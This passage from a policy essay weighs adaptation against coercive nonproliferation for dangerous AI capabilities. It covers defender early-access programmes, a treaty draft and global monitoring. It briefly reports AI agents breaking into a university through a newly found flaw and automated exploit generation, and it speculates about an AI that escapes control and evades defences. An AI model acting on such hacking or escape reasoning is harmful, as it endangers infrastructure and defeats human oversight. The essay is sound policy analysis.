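Toner suggests using the time to train the people who run critical infrastructure, build new AI capabilities into defensive software before attackers can get them, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she lists checks on DNA orders, stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and research on drugs and vaccines that work against many pathogens. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers the list only as a sketch.

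### Three chances to reduce the harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, provide a way to sort such measures. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

In their account, AI causes harm in a series of steps. A developer creates a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, the use causes some initial harm, and further damage follows. Adaptation acts only on the steps after the capability spreads. It can make harmful use rarer (avoidance), make the use less likely to succeed (defence), or limit the damage after it succeeds (remedy).

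A terrorist group might download a capable model and use it to try to cut off the power to a city with a large hospital. At the avoidance stage, states can agree to track and prosecute such groups across borders. The threat of prison won't deter attackers who don't mind being caught, but a power company can also disconnect its control systems from the public internet, which works against them too. Many operators still haven't done this. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* described a campaign against exposed industrial control systems in both countries.

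At the defence stage, the power company can use AI to find and repair flaws in its software. Operators can also share details of intrusions, so that a trick that worked on one company fails on the next. If the group gets in anyway, the remedy stage begins. The hospital switches to backup power, and engineers restart the grid using a procedure they have rehearsed.

Remedies often rely on neighbours whose equipment still works. *UNM Health Shuts Clinics and Diverts Patients During Security Incident* (Paganini, 2026) reports that UNM Health, a hospital system in New Mexico, diverted ambulances, cancelled appointments and paused some care while it contained a security incident in November 2026. Diverting ambulances is sensible when one hospital system is affected, but it would not help much if attackers disabled every hospital in the state on the same day.

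The effects of the three stages multiply, so no single measure has to be especially good for the total harm to fall sharply. Suppose criminals would make 100 attempts on hospitals in a year, 20 would succeed, and each success would cost £10 million, for a total of £200 million. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the chance that each one succeeds, and remedy halves the cost of each success, the total falls to £25 million.

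Bernardi and colleagues use their examples to illustrate the framework, and don't claim that these particular measures are the right ones. They also note that societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its harms, which is a discouraging precedent for adapting quickly to AI.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that measures like these should be the main defence against misuse, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* and a 2026 follow-up, both published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want governments to build resilience, a society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm.

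Part of their reasoning is that a model usually can't detect its user's intent. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, so a model that refuses every suspicious request will also refuse many honest ones. An email filter or browser warning works at the point of attack, whether a person or a model wrote the message. Likewise, a supplier that refuses to sell dangerous materials to a stranger stops him whether he learned what to buy from a chatbot or a textbook.

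They also point to the early internet, when self-spreading programs called worms did billions of dollars of damage and teenagers could take down major shopping sites and search engines. Without governments restricting computers, companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, testing software automatically and getting better at distributing repairs. For years, some of the automatic testing tools have been far better than people at finding flaws. Anyone can download them, but defenders have gained more from them than attackers have, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

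This precedent is somewhat less reassuring than it sounds. When a traditional testing tool found a crash, a skilled person still had to turn it into an attack, but that is changing. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), Google found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a newly released patch into a working attack on everyone who hasn't installed it.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a smooth transition either, and say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They want AI-assisted security testing for these organisations, and rewards for people who find flaws in products made by non-technology companies. For biology, they propose better checks on orders for synthetic DNA, AI that assesses how dangerous a new compound might be, and closer tracking of dangerous materials. They would also ask trusted experts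 to try to make dangerous compounds using AI, to find gaps in these protections before attackers do.

Most of this would be worth doing even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, yet governments have done so little of it. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the way governments work, especially in the United States. Resilience requires legislators to find money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of local bodies to change what they do, and any of them can delay the work. By contrast, the president can restrict a handful of AI companies on his own authority, which is also morally satisfying because the burden falls on the people who created the risk.

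*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives governments a more selfish reason to spend the money. If AI accidents and attacks become routine, a country that suffers less from them keeps more of what it gains from AI, and could overtake a rival that adopted AI first. Jackson supports this argument about incentives with hypothetical scenarios rather than evidence that resilient countries do better.

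### What defenders did with early access

The most direct way to use a buffer is to give defenders a powerful model before attackers can get one like it. Anthropic began doing this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could repair important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks the partners found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older model. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to a summary in Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

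Repairing flaws has been much slower than finding them. Anthropic has also been searching open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers. It publishes a running count of what happens to the flaws it reports. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the count in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
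|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a repair | 97 | 629 |
| No known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |

The share repaired doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known repair tripled. Some of those reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs. But a repair protects nobody until users install it. Anthropic also had almost 38,000 suspected flaws in total, most of which no outside firm had checked. By May, some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

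Anthropic sells the model that finds the flaws, so its numbers deserve some suspicion. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the company's public count with its detailed ledger in September and found 421 repaired flaws in the count but 202 in the ledger. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, so he isn't neutral either. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complains that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. The maintainers' ratings suggest that the flaws are probably less serious than Anthropic's early announcements implied, but both the count and the ledger show far more reports than repairs.

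Large companies can repair their own products faster. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November 2026, after averaging about 100 a month in 2025. But in CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026), security experts and US officials say that rushed repairs probably contributed to recent outages in banking and travel, though the causes are still unclear. The same article reports that attackers are known to have used 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026. A defender who could predict which flaws attackers would use could put off repairing the rest, almost 99 per cent of the total.

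Some tools instead protect systems while their owners work on a proper repair. The next edition of Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes Shirudo, which OpenAI and Cisco built because repairs to Linux systems can take weeks. Shirudo blocks the specific behaviour that a flaw depends on, without requiring a restart.

OpenAI's early-access programme is called Daybreak. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) says that 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it by September 2026, when OpenAI promised $1 billion for defenders with small budgets, such as water companies, grid operators and local governments. The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months. They can use it to find flaws and draft repairs, but not to buy a new pump controller or pay someone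 to install it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and that fixes exist for all four. In a wider European review using several companies' models, software maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 suspected flaws they assessed. Poland's national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in widely used router software, then confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped the attacks it had seen. The Polish example is the most convincing because the team checked the fixes against real attacks.

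Progress on biology and public funding is harder to measure. The checks on DNA orders that Toner had in mind came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The United States has since issued new rules, but they don't show how many dangerous orders companies will catch. Bernardi and colleagues mention that two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, had already funded work on protecting infrastructure against AI that finds flaws in it. Narayanan and Kapoor still call the government's record on resilience underwhelming. One of the few recent efforts they could point to was a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination.

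### A three-year upgrade

A hypothetical country has 3,600 hospitals and utilities that need new equipment, trained staff and tested backups. Its engineers can upgrade 100 a month, so the whole job takes three years. They start upgrading when the buffer opens, and each facility is vulnerable from the day the buffer closes until its upgrade is complete. The three years are an assumption, and real upgrades could be faster or much slower.

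If the engineers have done *m* months of work when the dangerous capability becomes widely available, the average facility is exposed for (36 − *m*)²/72 months. A two-year buffer matches Toner's rough figure for how long a capability takes to reach a laptop. The country gets a four-month buffer if nobody anticipates the capability until a closed model has it, and an open-weight model follows at the recent average pace. An algorithmic breakthrough that spreads immediately leaves almost no buffer.

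| Situation | Facilities exposed when the capability spreads | Months until all are safe | Average exposure per facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year buffer | 1,200 | 12 | 2 months |
| Four-month buffer | 3,200 | 32 | 14.2 months |
| No buffer | 3,600 | 36 | 18 months |
| Four-month buffer, work began a year earlier | 2,000 | 20 | 5.6 months |
| No buffer, work began a year earlier | 2,400 | 24 | 8 months |

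The four-month buffer is not much better than none. A breakthrough that removes a two-year buffer makes the average exposure nine times as long, while one that removes a four-month buffer lengthens it by only about a quarter, because the country was mostly unprepared anyway. So if buffers are already down to a few months, premise 4 doesn't depend much on a breakthrough, since upgrades on this scale would come too late with or without one.

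The last two rows are more encouraging. A country that starts a year early and gets no buffer is better off than one that starts on time and gets four months. A year of work done for another reason, such as ordinary ransomware, helps as much as a year of warning about AI. Doubling the number of engineers would also help, reducing average exposure under the four-month buffer from 14.2 months to 5.4.

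Officials can also choose which facilities the engineers work on first. If they start with the 600 that account for most of the possible deaths, the engineers can finish those in six months. With a four-month buffer, 200 of them would still be exposed when the buffer ends, for two months at most.

Those who are exposed may not be attacked right away, because many potential attackers will take a while to notice a new opportunity. But attackers don't have to retrain staff or replace machinery first, and some are already using AI agents. *Week in review* describes a group with links to China that gave its agents a list of targets and told them to break in. After failing for nearly a day to get into a university's servers, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program and used it to get in. Defenders no longer have time to adapt before attackers can use AI for hacking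 at this level.

### When preparation isn't enough

The average exposure in the table is a reasonable guide to harm that builds up gradually, as with ransomware, but a poor guide to a contagious and untreatable pathogen, because one release in the first week could be worse than every cyberattack of the following three years. Bernardi and colleagues warn that adaptation is especially likely to fall short when a harm becomes permanent unless it is stopped immediately. Remedies can't do much in such cases, so avoidance and defence have to be in place before the buffer ends. That may be easier than it sounds, since far fewer companies sell synthetic DNA than run hospitals, and checking their orders doesn't require rebuilding infrastructure such as power stations.

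Several threats may also arrive at once. If half the engineers in the imaginary country have to deal with another threat, the upgrade takes six years instead of three, and with a four-month buffer the average facility is exposed for about 32 months. Toner concedes that she doesn't like society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new kinds of attack appear within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil. Even with a single threat, she says, the buffer might be too short or the necessary changes too hard to make.

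She also limits her argument to misuse. People have often had to adapt to criminals' use of new tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against those. Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic, because an AI that escaped control would face the same power-grid defences as a human hacker. They also regard catastrophic loss of control as speculative, meaning that the true risk could be zero. Better-protected grids probably would help against a system of roughly human ability. But an adaptation buffer depends on defenders knowing what to prepare for, and a system that kept improving could find ways round each defence while people were still installing it.

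Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that relying on nonproliferation can leave a country undefended if it fails. Suppose a government neglects to protect its hospitals and utilities because nobody is supposed to have the dangerous model. If someone then discovers a cheap training method, the government loses control of the capability and has no defences to fall back on. The country would be in the third row of the table, when building those defences could have put it in the fifth.

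This is a strong reason to begin upgrading early, even for people who favour tight controls, because the work is useful whether or not the controls hold. It doesn't show that the upgrades would be enough, and a government could also delay the spread of a capability while it prepares. A supporter of coercive global governance could accept all of this and still say that no amount of preparation makes an engineered plague tolerable. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible when a single successful attack would do irreversible harm, the breakthrough leaves no buffer before attackers can use it, and the country hasn't started upgrading.

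## What it would take to stop the spread by force

If defenders can't prepare in time, governments might try to permanently keep a dangerous capability from almost everyone. According to premise 5, only near-total monitoring, enforced in every state, could do this. The premise could be wrong, because milder measures might be enough or even near-total monitoring might fail.

Toner imagines a bomb that needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Her example shows why milder measures tend to stop working over time. The table applies her idea to AI, supposing that a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today and that the number falls by two-thirds each year. The last column relies on rough judgements about which clusters governments could find, taken from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*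 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI.

| Years from now | Chips needed | How hard the cluster is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | Probably easy |
| 2 | 1,100 | Unclear |
| 4 | 120 | Close to the size at which the search becomes quite difficult |
| 6 | 14 | Quite difficult |
| 8 | 1 or 2 | Quite difficult, since it fits in a desktop computer |

At first, when 10,000 chips are needed, inspectors can look for a huge building with a high electricity bill. By the sixth year, 14 chips are enough, so inspectors have to go through sales records, offices and university basements, and almost everyone they inspect is doing something harmless. The search is more invasive but less effective, because 14 chips are easy to hide and could be in many places. A 1,000-fold breakthrough would cut the requirement from 10,000 chips to ten immediately.

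### The ladder of measures

Governments have many options between doing nothing and watching everybody. The table lists seven, roughly in order of how much force they need and how many people they affect.

| Measure | What it controls | Who bears the burden | After a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Sales of advanced chips to some countries | Chip companies and foreign buyers | Still slow down rivals at the frontier, but can't keep ten chips from a small group |
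| Oversight of frontier developers | Training and release of the most capable models | A few large companies | Covers the company that finds the new method, but not the people who copy it |
| Limits on open weights | Publication of trained models | Developers, and everyone who relies on free models | Newcomers can train their own models instead |
| Registration of small clusters | Groups of perhaps 16 chips or more | Universities, businesses and a few rich hobbyists | Fails once fewer chips are enough |
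| Limits on research and publication | Discovery and spread of better methods | Researchers, teachers and publishers | Might have prevented the breakthrough, but can't recall a method that has leaked |
| Monitoring of individuals | What people do with ordinary computers | Everyone | Could still work, if the monitors can recognise the forbidden activity |
| Compulsion of states that refuse | Governments that won't enforce the rules | People in those countries, and anyone caught up in a war | Can destroy a data centre, but not a method or a hidden desktop computer |

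The order is only approximate. For instance, a ban on publishing certain algorithms would directly affect fewer people than a ban on open-weight models, but many would consider it a more serious attack on freedom. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest three signs that a measure is extraordinary: it targets harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, it restricts people who aren't responsible for those harms, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. Monitoring everyone's computer would certainly show the second sign, and in an emergency it would probably show all three.

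Existing instruments are mostly near the bottom of the ladder. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a modest step because countries routinely restrict sensitive exports. The European Union's AI Act provides for oversight of developers. Under it, the European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models and, if necessary, have a model withdrawn from the European market. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. Axios reported that month that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Talks compel nobody, so they don't belong on the ladder, although Scher and colleagues include hotlines between the two governments among the steps that could prepare for their treaty. None of these instruments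 lets a government inspect a small private cluster in another country.

### Treating chips like enriched uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a nonproliferation regime that stays on the lower half of the ladder. It targets "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, and has three pillars. Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and preventing smuggling. Information security means protecting model weights and sensitive research from theft. AI security means building safeguards into models and checking how customers use them, much as DNA synthesis companies check their orders.

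Under the proposed compute security rules, a company selling advanced chips would need a licence naming the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to count the chips, watch them between visits through cameras that reveal tampering, and confirm that owners had destroyed any chips they reported as broken.

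The chips themselves could also help enforce controls. A chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known points, and switch itself off if it is in the wrong country. It could require regular permission to keep working, or refuse to connect to chips that aren't on an approved list.

This would make it much harder to divert thousands of chips from Singapore to China, the example Hendrycks and colleagues give. It would do less to stop a terrorist in Singapore, since knowing a chip's location to within 50 kilometres doesn't reveal who is using it. The approved list might stop him from connecting a dozen chips, but only if their owner had installed the necessary software. Toner is pessimistic about using such features against terrorists, but she thinks they might help the United States and China verify an agreement about frontier AI.

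Hendrycks and colleagues justify the focus on chips with a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. This is good evidence that more compute usually produces better models, but it doesn't establish that a given capability will always need the same amount. After a breakthrough, chips that a terrorist bought legally years earlier might be enough.

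Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival superpowers to use a different form of coercion, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that feared a rival's AI project would start by spying on it, then secretly damage its training runs, then openly attack its cooling or power supply. If none of that worked, it might bomb the data centre or threaten unrelated targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat would deter any government from trying to dominate the others with AI, because data centres are hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building it normally. But the threat only works against large projects. Six people with a few graphics cards have no power station to attack, and their government may not know they exist.

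### A treaty with limits on research

The MIRI draft goes much further. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They worry more about loss of control than terrorism, but they say a halt would also reduce misuse. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

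Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. Its main limits on hardware and training are as follows:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, which is less than DeepSeek and other companies were already using in 2025.
- Anyone who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
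- Smaller training runs need no permission.
- Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips must keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors can check what it is doing. Governments have 120 days to find all such clusters.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so not many individuals would own a cluster that large. Scher and colleagues calculate that an unregistered cluster of that size, running efficiently, would take about a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² operations and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

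If a breakthrough made training 100 times more efficient, a model that used to take 10²⁴ operations would take 10²², and someone with 16 chips could train it in a week instead of two years, without telling anybody. Ordinary progress of threefold a year would have the same effect after about four years. To restore the two-year wait, the coalition would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about a sixth of one chip, roughly the power of an expensive gaming card.

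Scher and colleagues say that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving. They say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor these computers, and that doing so would be morally undesirable in any case. They therefore propose restricting the research. Their draft covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, make AI chips more efficient, or allow models to be trained outside monitored facilities. The coalition would prohibit the most dangerous of this work and monitor the rest. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the prohibited research. Applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

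To enforce this, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Monitoring that many people seems manageable, but around 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If an average programmer could copy a breakthrough, watching the best 5,000 researchers after it leaked would accomplish little.

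Secrecy of this kind has some precedent. Since 1946, US law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The scarcity of uranium and plutonium also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas someone who learns a training method might need only a computer they already own.

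The restrictions also do little about models that already exist. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone could download many of them. The draft lets people keep using these models but forbids retraining one with more than 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues say that if developers had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would also have to control how people run models, which would be more invasive. They judged in November 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. Companies have since released much more capable open-weight models, so that judgement may be out of date.

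### States that refuse

Even the strictest rules do little if a country can stay outside them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, Chinese companies would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up.

Their draft therefore allows members to use force against countries that never signed. Members would begin with trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Members could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

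Governments have taken similar measures to stop nuclear programmes. Scher and colleagues mention Stuxnet, a computer program that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. They also mention North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. These campaigns targeted a few conspicuous facilities. If the danger were a training method that ran on gaming cards, bombing a data centre wouldn't remove it. The coalition would have to make the other government police its own population, or occupy the country and do the policing itself.

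The two leaders, the United States and China, would be even harder to compel. The coalition can demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, but only if every member of its executive council agrees. At the start they are the council's only members, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its spies and would receive everything the coalition's technical staff learned. This might be enough to reveal a secret data centre, but probably not to prove that nobody in a country of over a billion people was training a model at home.

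### A camera round every neck

Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", with its deliberately Orwellian names, illustrates what near-total monitoring might look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. It sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the video and can ask the wearer to explain, or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles.

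Bostrom says that if the system cost around $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He uses the $140 as an illustration and doesn't estimate when the price will fall that far. He also says the system might save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

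The human reviewers alone would be a large workforce. Suppose each person triggers an alert once every 1,000 days, and a reviewer takes ten minutes to deal with it. Eight billion people would produce eight million alerts a day, enough to occupy about 167,000 reviewers working eight hours each. The world could afford that, but one alert per person every 1,000 days is a demanding standard for a device that monitors people as they cook, argue and handle chemicals at work.

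Bostrom says feasibility depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether monitors can tell them apart from permitted activities. A person building a bomb out of glass and metal would be fairly easy to recognise. Training a forbidden model might look like someone starting a program and leaving it to run. The tag could read the screen, so encryption wouldn't help, but the monitoring software would still have to distinguish a dangerous training run from a student's homework or a film-maker's special effects. It would have a better chance of catching a biological attack at a later stage, when the attacker had to handle equipment and materials.

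Bostrom thinks a government might have only days or hours of warning, which would be too little time to build such a system after the breakthrough. He suggests states could build the capacity in advance and leave most of it unused until an emergency, although he accepts that this would make oppression more likely. A smaller version would put tags only on people listed as being of special concern. It would be cheaper and would spare most of the population, but it would miss an attacker who wasn't on the list.

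### How reliable the monitoring would have to be

Suppose people make 100 attempts a year to cause a catastrophe, and the authorities stop each one independently with probability *r*. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds in a year is then 1 − *r*¹⁰⁰.

| Share of attempts stopped | Chance of a success in one year | Chance of a success in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | Almost 100% |
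| 99.9% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 9.5% |

A police force that prevented 99 per cent of murders would be exceptionally good, but stopping 99 per cent of attempts here would probably still allow a catastrophe within a year. Even stopping 99.99 per cent would leave nearly a one in ten chance of catastrophe over a decade. The calculation also assumes that the failures are unrelated. If somebody published a way to fool the tags online, many attempts could succeed at once.

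These standards apply when one success is enough to devastate civilisation, as it might be with a sufficiently contagious pathogen. A system that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would let through about one a year. If devastation took a dozen successes, that rate would be horrible, but civilisation would have time to respond between attacks.

The regime would also have to be global. Suppose the authorities stop 99.9 per cent of attempts everywhere except in one country of eight million people, a thousandth of the world's population, where they stop none. If a thousandth of all attempts happen there, the yearly chance of a success roughly doubles, from 9.5 to 18 per cent. It rises much further if attackers move there to avoid being stopped. Bostrom compares a state that refuses to monitor its citizens to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

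Several imperfect barriers could together provide this reliability. If checks on DNA orders stopped nine in ten biological attacks and ordinary police work stopped nine in ten of the rest, together they would stop 99 per cent. Two more barriers that each stopped nine in ten of the remainder would bring the total to 99.99 per cent. The barriers would have to be fairly independent, since a person clever enough to deceive a DNA company may also be good at avoiding the police. Such barriers are a serious alternative to putting a camera on everyone when an attack needs materials or services that governments can control. Fewer are available against attacks that need only a computer, such as hacking.

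Monitoring would also flag innocent people. Bostrom's guess of one undeterrable person in a million would mean 8,000 plotters among eight billion people. If a single screening identified all of them but wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it would flag about eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for each plotter. If the screening were repeated every day and made errors at random at the same rate, it would flag about 30 per cent of humanity at least once in a year.

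Investigators could check each flagged person again before imprisoning anyone. If this second check wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the innocent people, about 8,000 of them would still be flagged, or one per plotter. But if it also cleared 5 per cent of the real plotters, 400 would go free, and the system could stop at most 95 per cent of attacks. To miss fewer plotters, investigators would have to accept more false alarms. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter, which for 8,000 plotters would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

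### Whether one step leads to the next

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that relies on nonproliferation will have to keep adding restrictions. Export controls won't keep a capability from spreading while companies publish open-weight models a few months behind the frontier, so the government will want to restrict those models too. It will also have to limit what customers can do with the best closed models over the internet. After that it might demand approval for every release, or stop researchers from moving abroad. They challenge supporters of such measures to say where they would stop.

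As the cost of a fixed capability falls, officials have to extend the rules to more people each year or give up on keeping the capability scarce. Slippery-slope arguments are often weak because they lack a mechanism like this one.

The historical examples in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay are more mixed. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first version would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied to people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released his code. Courts and later administrations undid most of this. But terrorism with dynamite contributed to a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance.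 In two of the three cases, the government ended up with less power than it had wanted. Legislators and courts can stop government power from growing, but doing so may mean accepting that the capability will spread.

How far enforcement escalates also depends on how long a government wants to stop a capability from spreading. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation want something modest when she presses them, such as a delay of a year or two before companies release new capabilities openly. A government can enforce a two-year delay without searching homes, but it can't rule out such searches if it wants to keep the capability from terrorists forever.

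The MIRI draft sets limits of 16 chips and 10²² operations, with no oversight of training below both. The head of the coalition's technical body could tighten these limits immediately for 30 days if delay would be dangerous, and the United States and China could then agree to make the change permanent. Scher and colleagues already suggest that the chip limit might have to fall to eight.

Supporters' best answer to the slippery-slope objection is to slow the fall in the computation needed for powerful AI. If limits on research reduced algorithmic progress from threefold a year to 1.5-fold, the computation needed for a given model would take about 11 years to fall from 10²⁴ operations to 10²², instead of four. If the limits prevented a breakthrough altogether, governments might never have a reason to monitor home computers. Supporters can present an early restriction on a few thousand researchers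 as a way to protect everyone else's privacy.

This could work for a while, because the largest past advances needed big clusters, which the treaty would also restrict. But Scher and colleagues say that an alternative to today's methods might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, that such projects would be much harder to detect, and that a major innovation could arrive with little warning. A secret discovery by a handful of people would make the milder rules useless.

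The early restrictions are also severe. A ban on teaching and publishing parts of computer science is already well up the ladder, and a government would have to impose it before anyone knew whether the breakthrough was possible. If the ban held, near-total monitoring would be unnecessary and premise 5 would be false. If it failed, governments would have to either let the capability spread and depend on other defences, or attempt a level of policing that no state has achieved, in every country at once.

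## The costs and dangers of a coercive global regime

Premise 6 is that if governments built the regime and it worked, so that nobody ever used a cheap, dangerous model to kill a billion people, the harm averted would outweigh the harm the regime caused. Some of that harm would occur every year, even if everyone in charge were honest, because monitoring takes away privacy and prohibitions slow research. Other harms might never occur but could be as bad as the catastrophe the regime exists to prevent. For instance, the regime could become a tyranny that nobody can remove, or start a war with countries that refuse to join.

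### The costs of a regime that works as intended

At Bostrom's illustrative price, watching everybody would cost a little under 1 per cent of world GDP, but the social harms may be greater than the expense. Bostrom accepts that people who think everything they say is recorded might become guarded and bland, and that an intolerant majority could impose its views on people who now find refuge in anonymity. Sex between men, for example, was a crime in England until 1967, and the police caught only a small share of those who broke the law. If everyone had worn a camera, the police could have caught nearly all of them, leaving far fewer free to argue that the law was wrong.

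The regime would also have to keep secrets from the people it governs. In the late 1970s an American magazine, *The Progressive*, decided to publish secrets about the hydrogen bomb, and the Department of Energy went to court to stop it. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that letting a few designated experts put topics off limits helped the nuclear establishment carry on as before. Bostrom mentions the case to explain why secrets get out, but it also illustrates a harm of secrecy. Citizens can't judge whether a prohibition is reasonable if officials can't tell them what it is for. A regime that guarded a training method would have this problem with every computer scientist it silenced.

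A coercive global regime could also prevent inventions, a harm that is harder to see. Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that central control suits tasks people already understand but does badly when nobody knows which approach will work. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit, but Zelenograd, its centrally run electronics city, could not match the many competing firms of Silicon Valley. In 1980 Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones. But about two-thirds of Japanese research spending went on improving processes, and the country stalled when innovation shifted to software. Frey credits American competition law with keeping the computer industry open to newcomers, for example by breaking up the telephone company AT&T.

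These countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Later results have also weakened Frey's evidence about AI. He pointed out that language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 and still scored only about 5 per cent on a reasoning test called ARC. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on the first version of that test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. Very large companies have therefore got further than he expected. But several of them were competing with each other, and a single authority would have no competitors.

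Even a small reduction in growth adds up. In a hypothetical case where the regime cut world economic growth from 3 per cent a year to 2, the world economy would be about 25 per cent smaller after 30 years than it would otherwise have been, and 50 per cent smaller after 71 years. The 50 per cent loss roughly matches Bostrom's economic threshold for devastation, but he has a collapse in mind, whereas this economy would still be four times as large as today's. A ban that affected only a few thousand researchers would probably cost much less, while a regime that kept most businesses from using capable AI might cost more.

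### How past tyrannies ended

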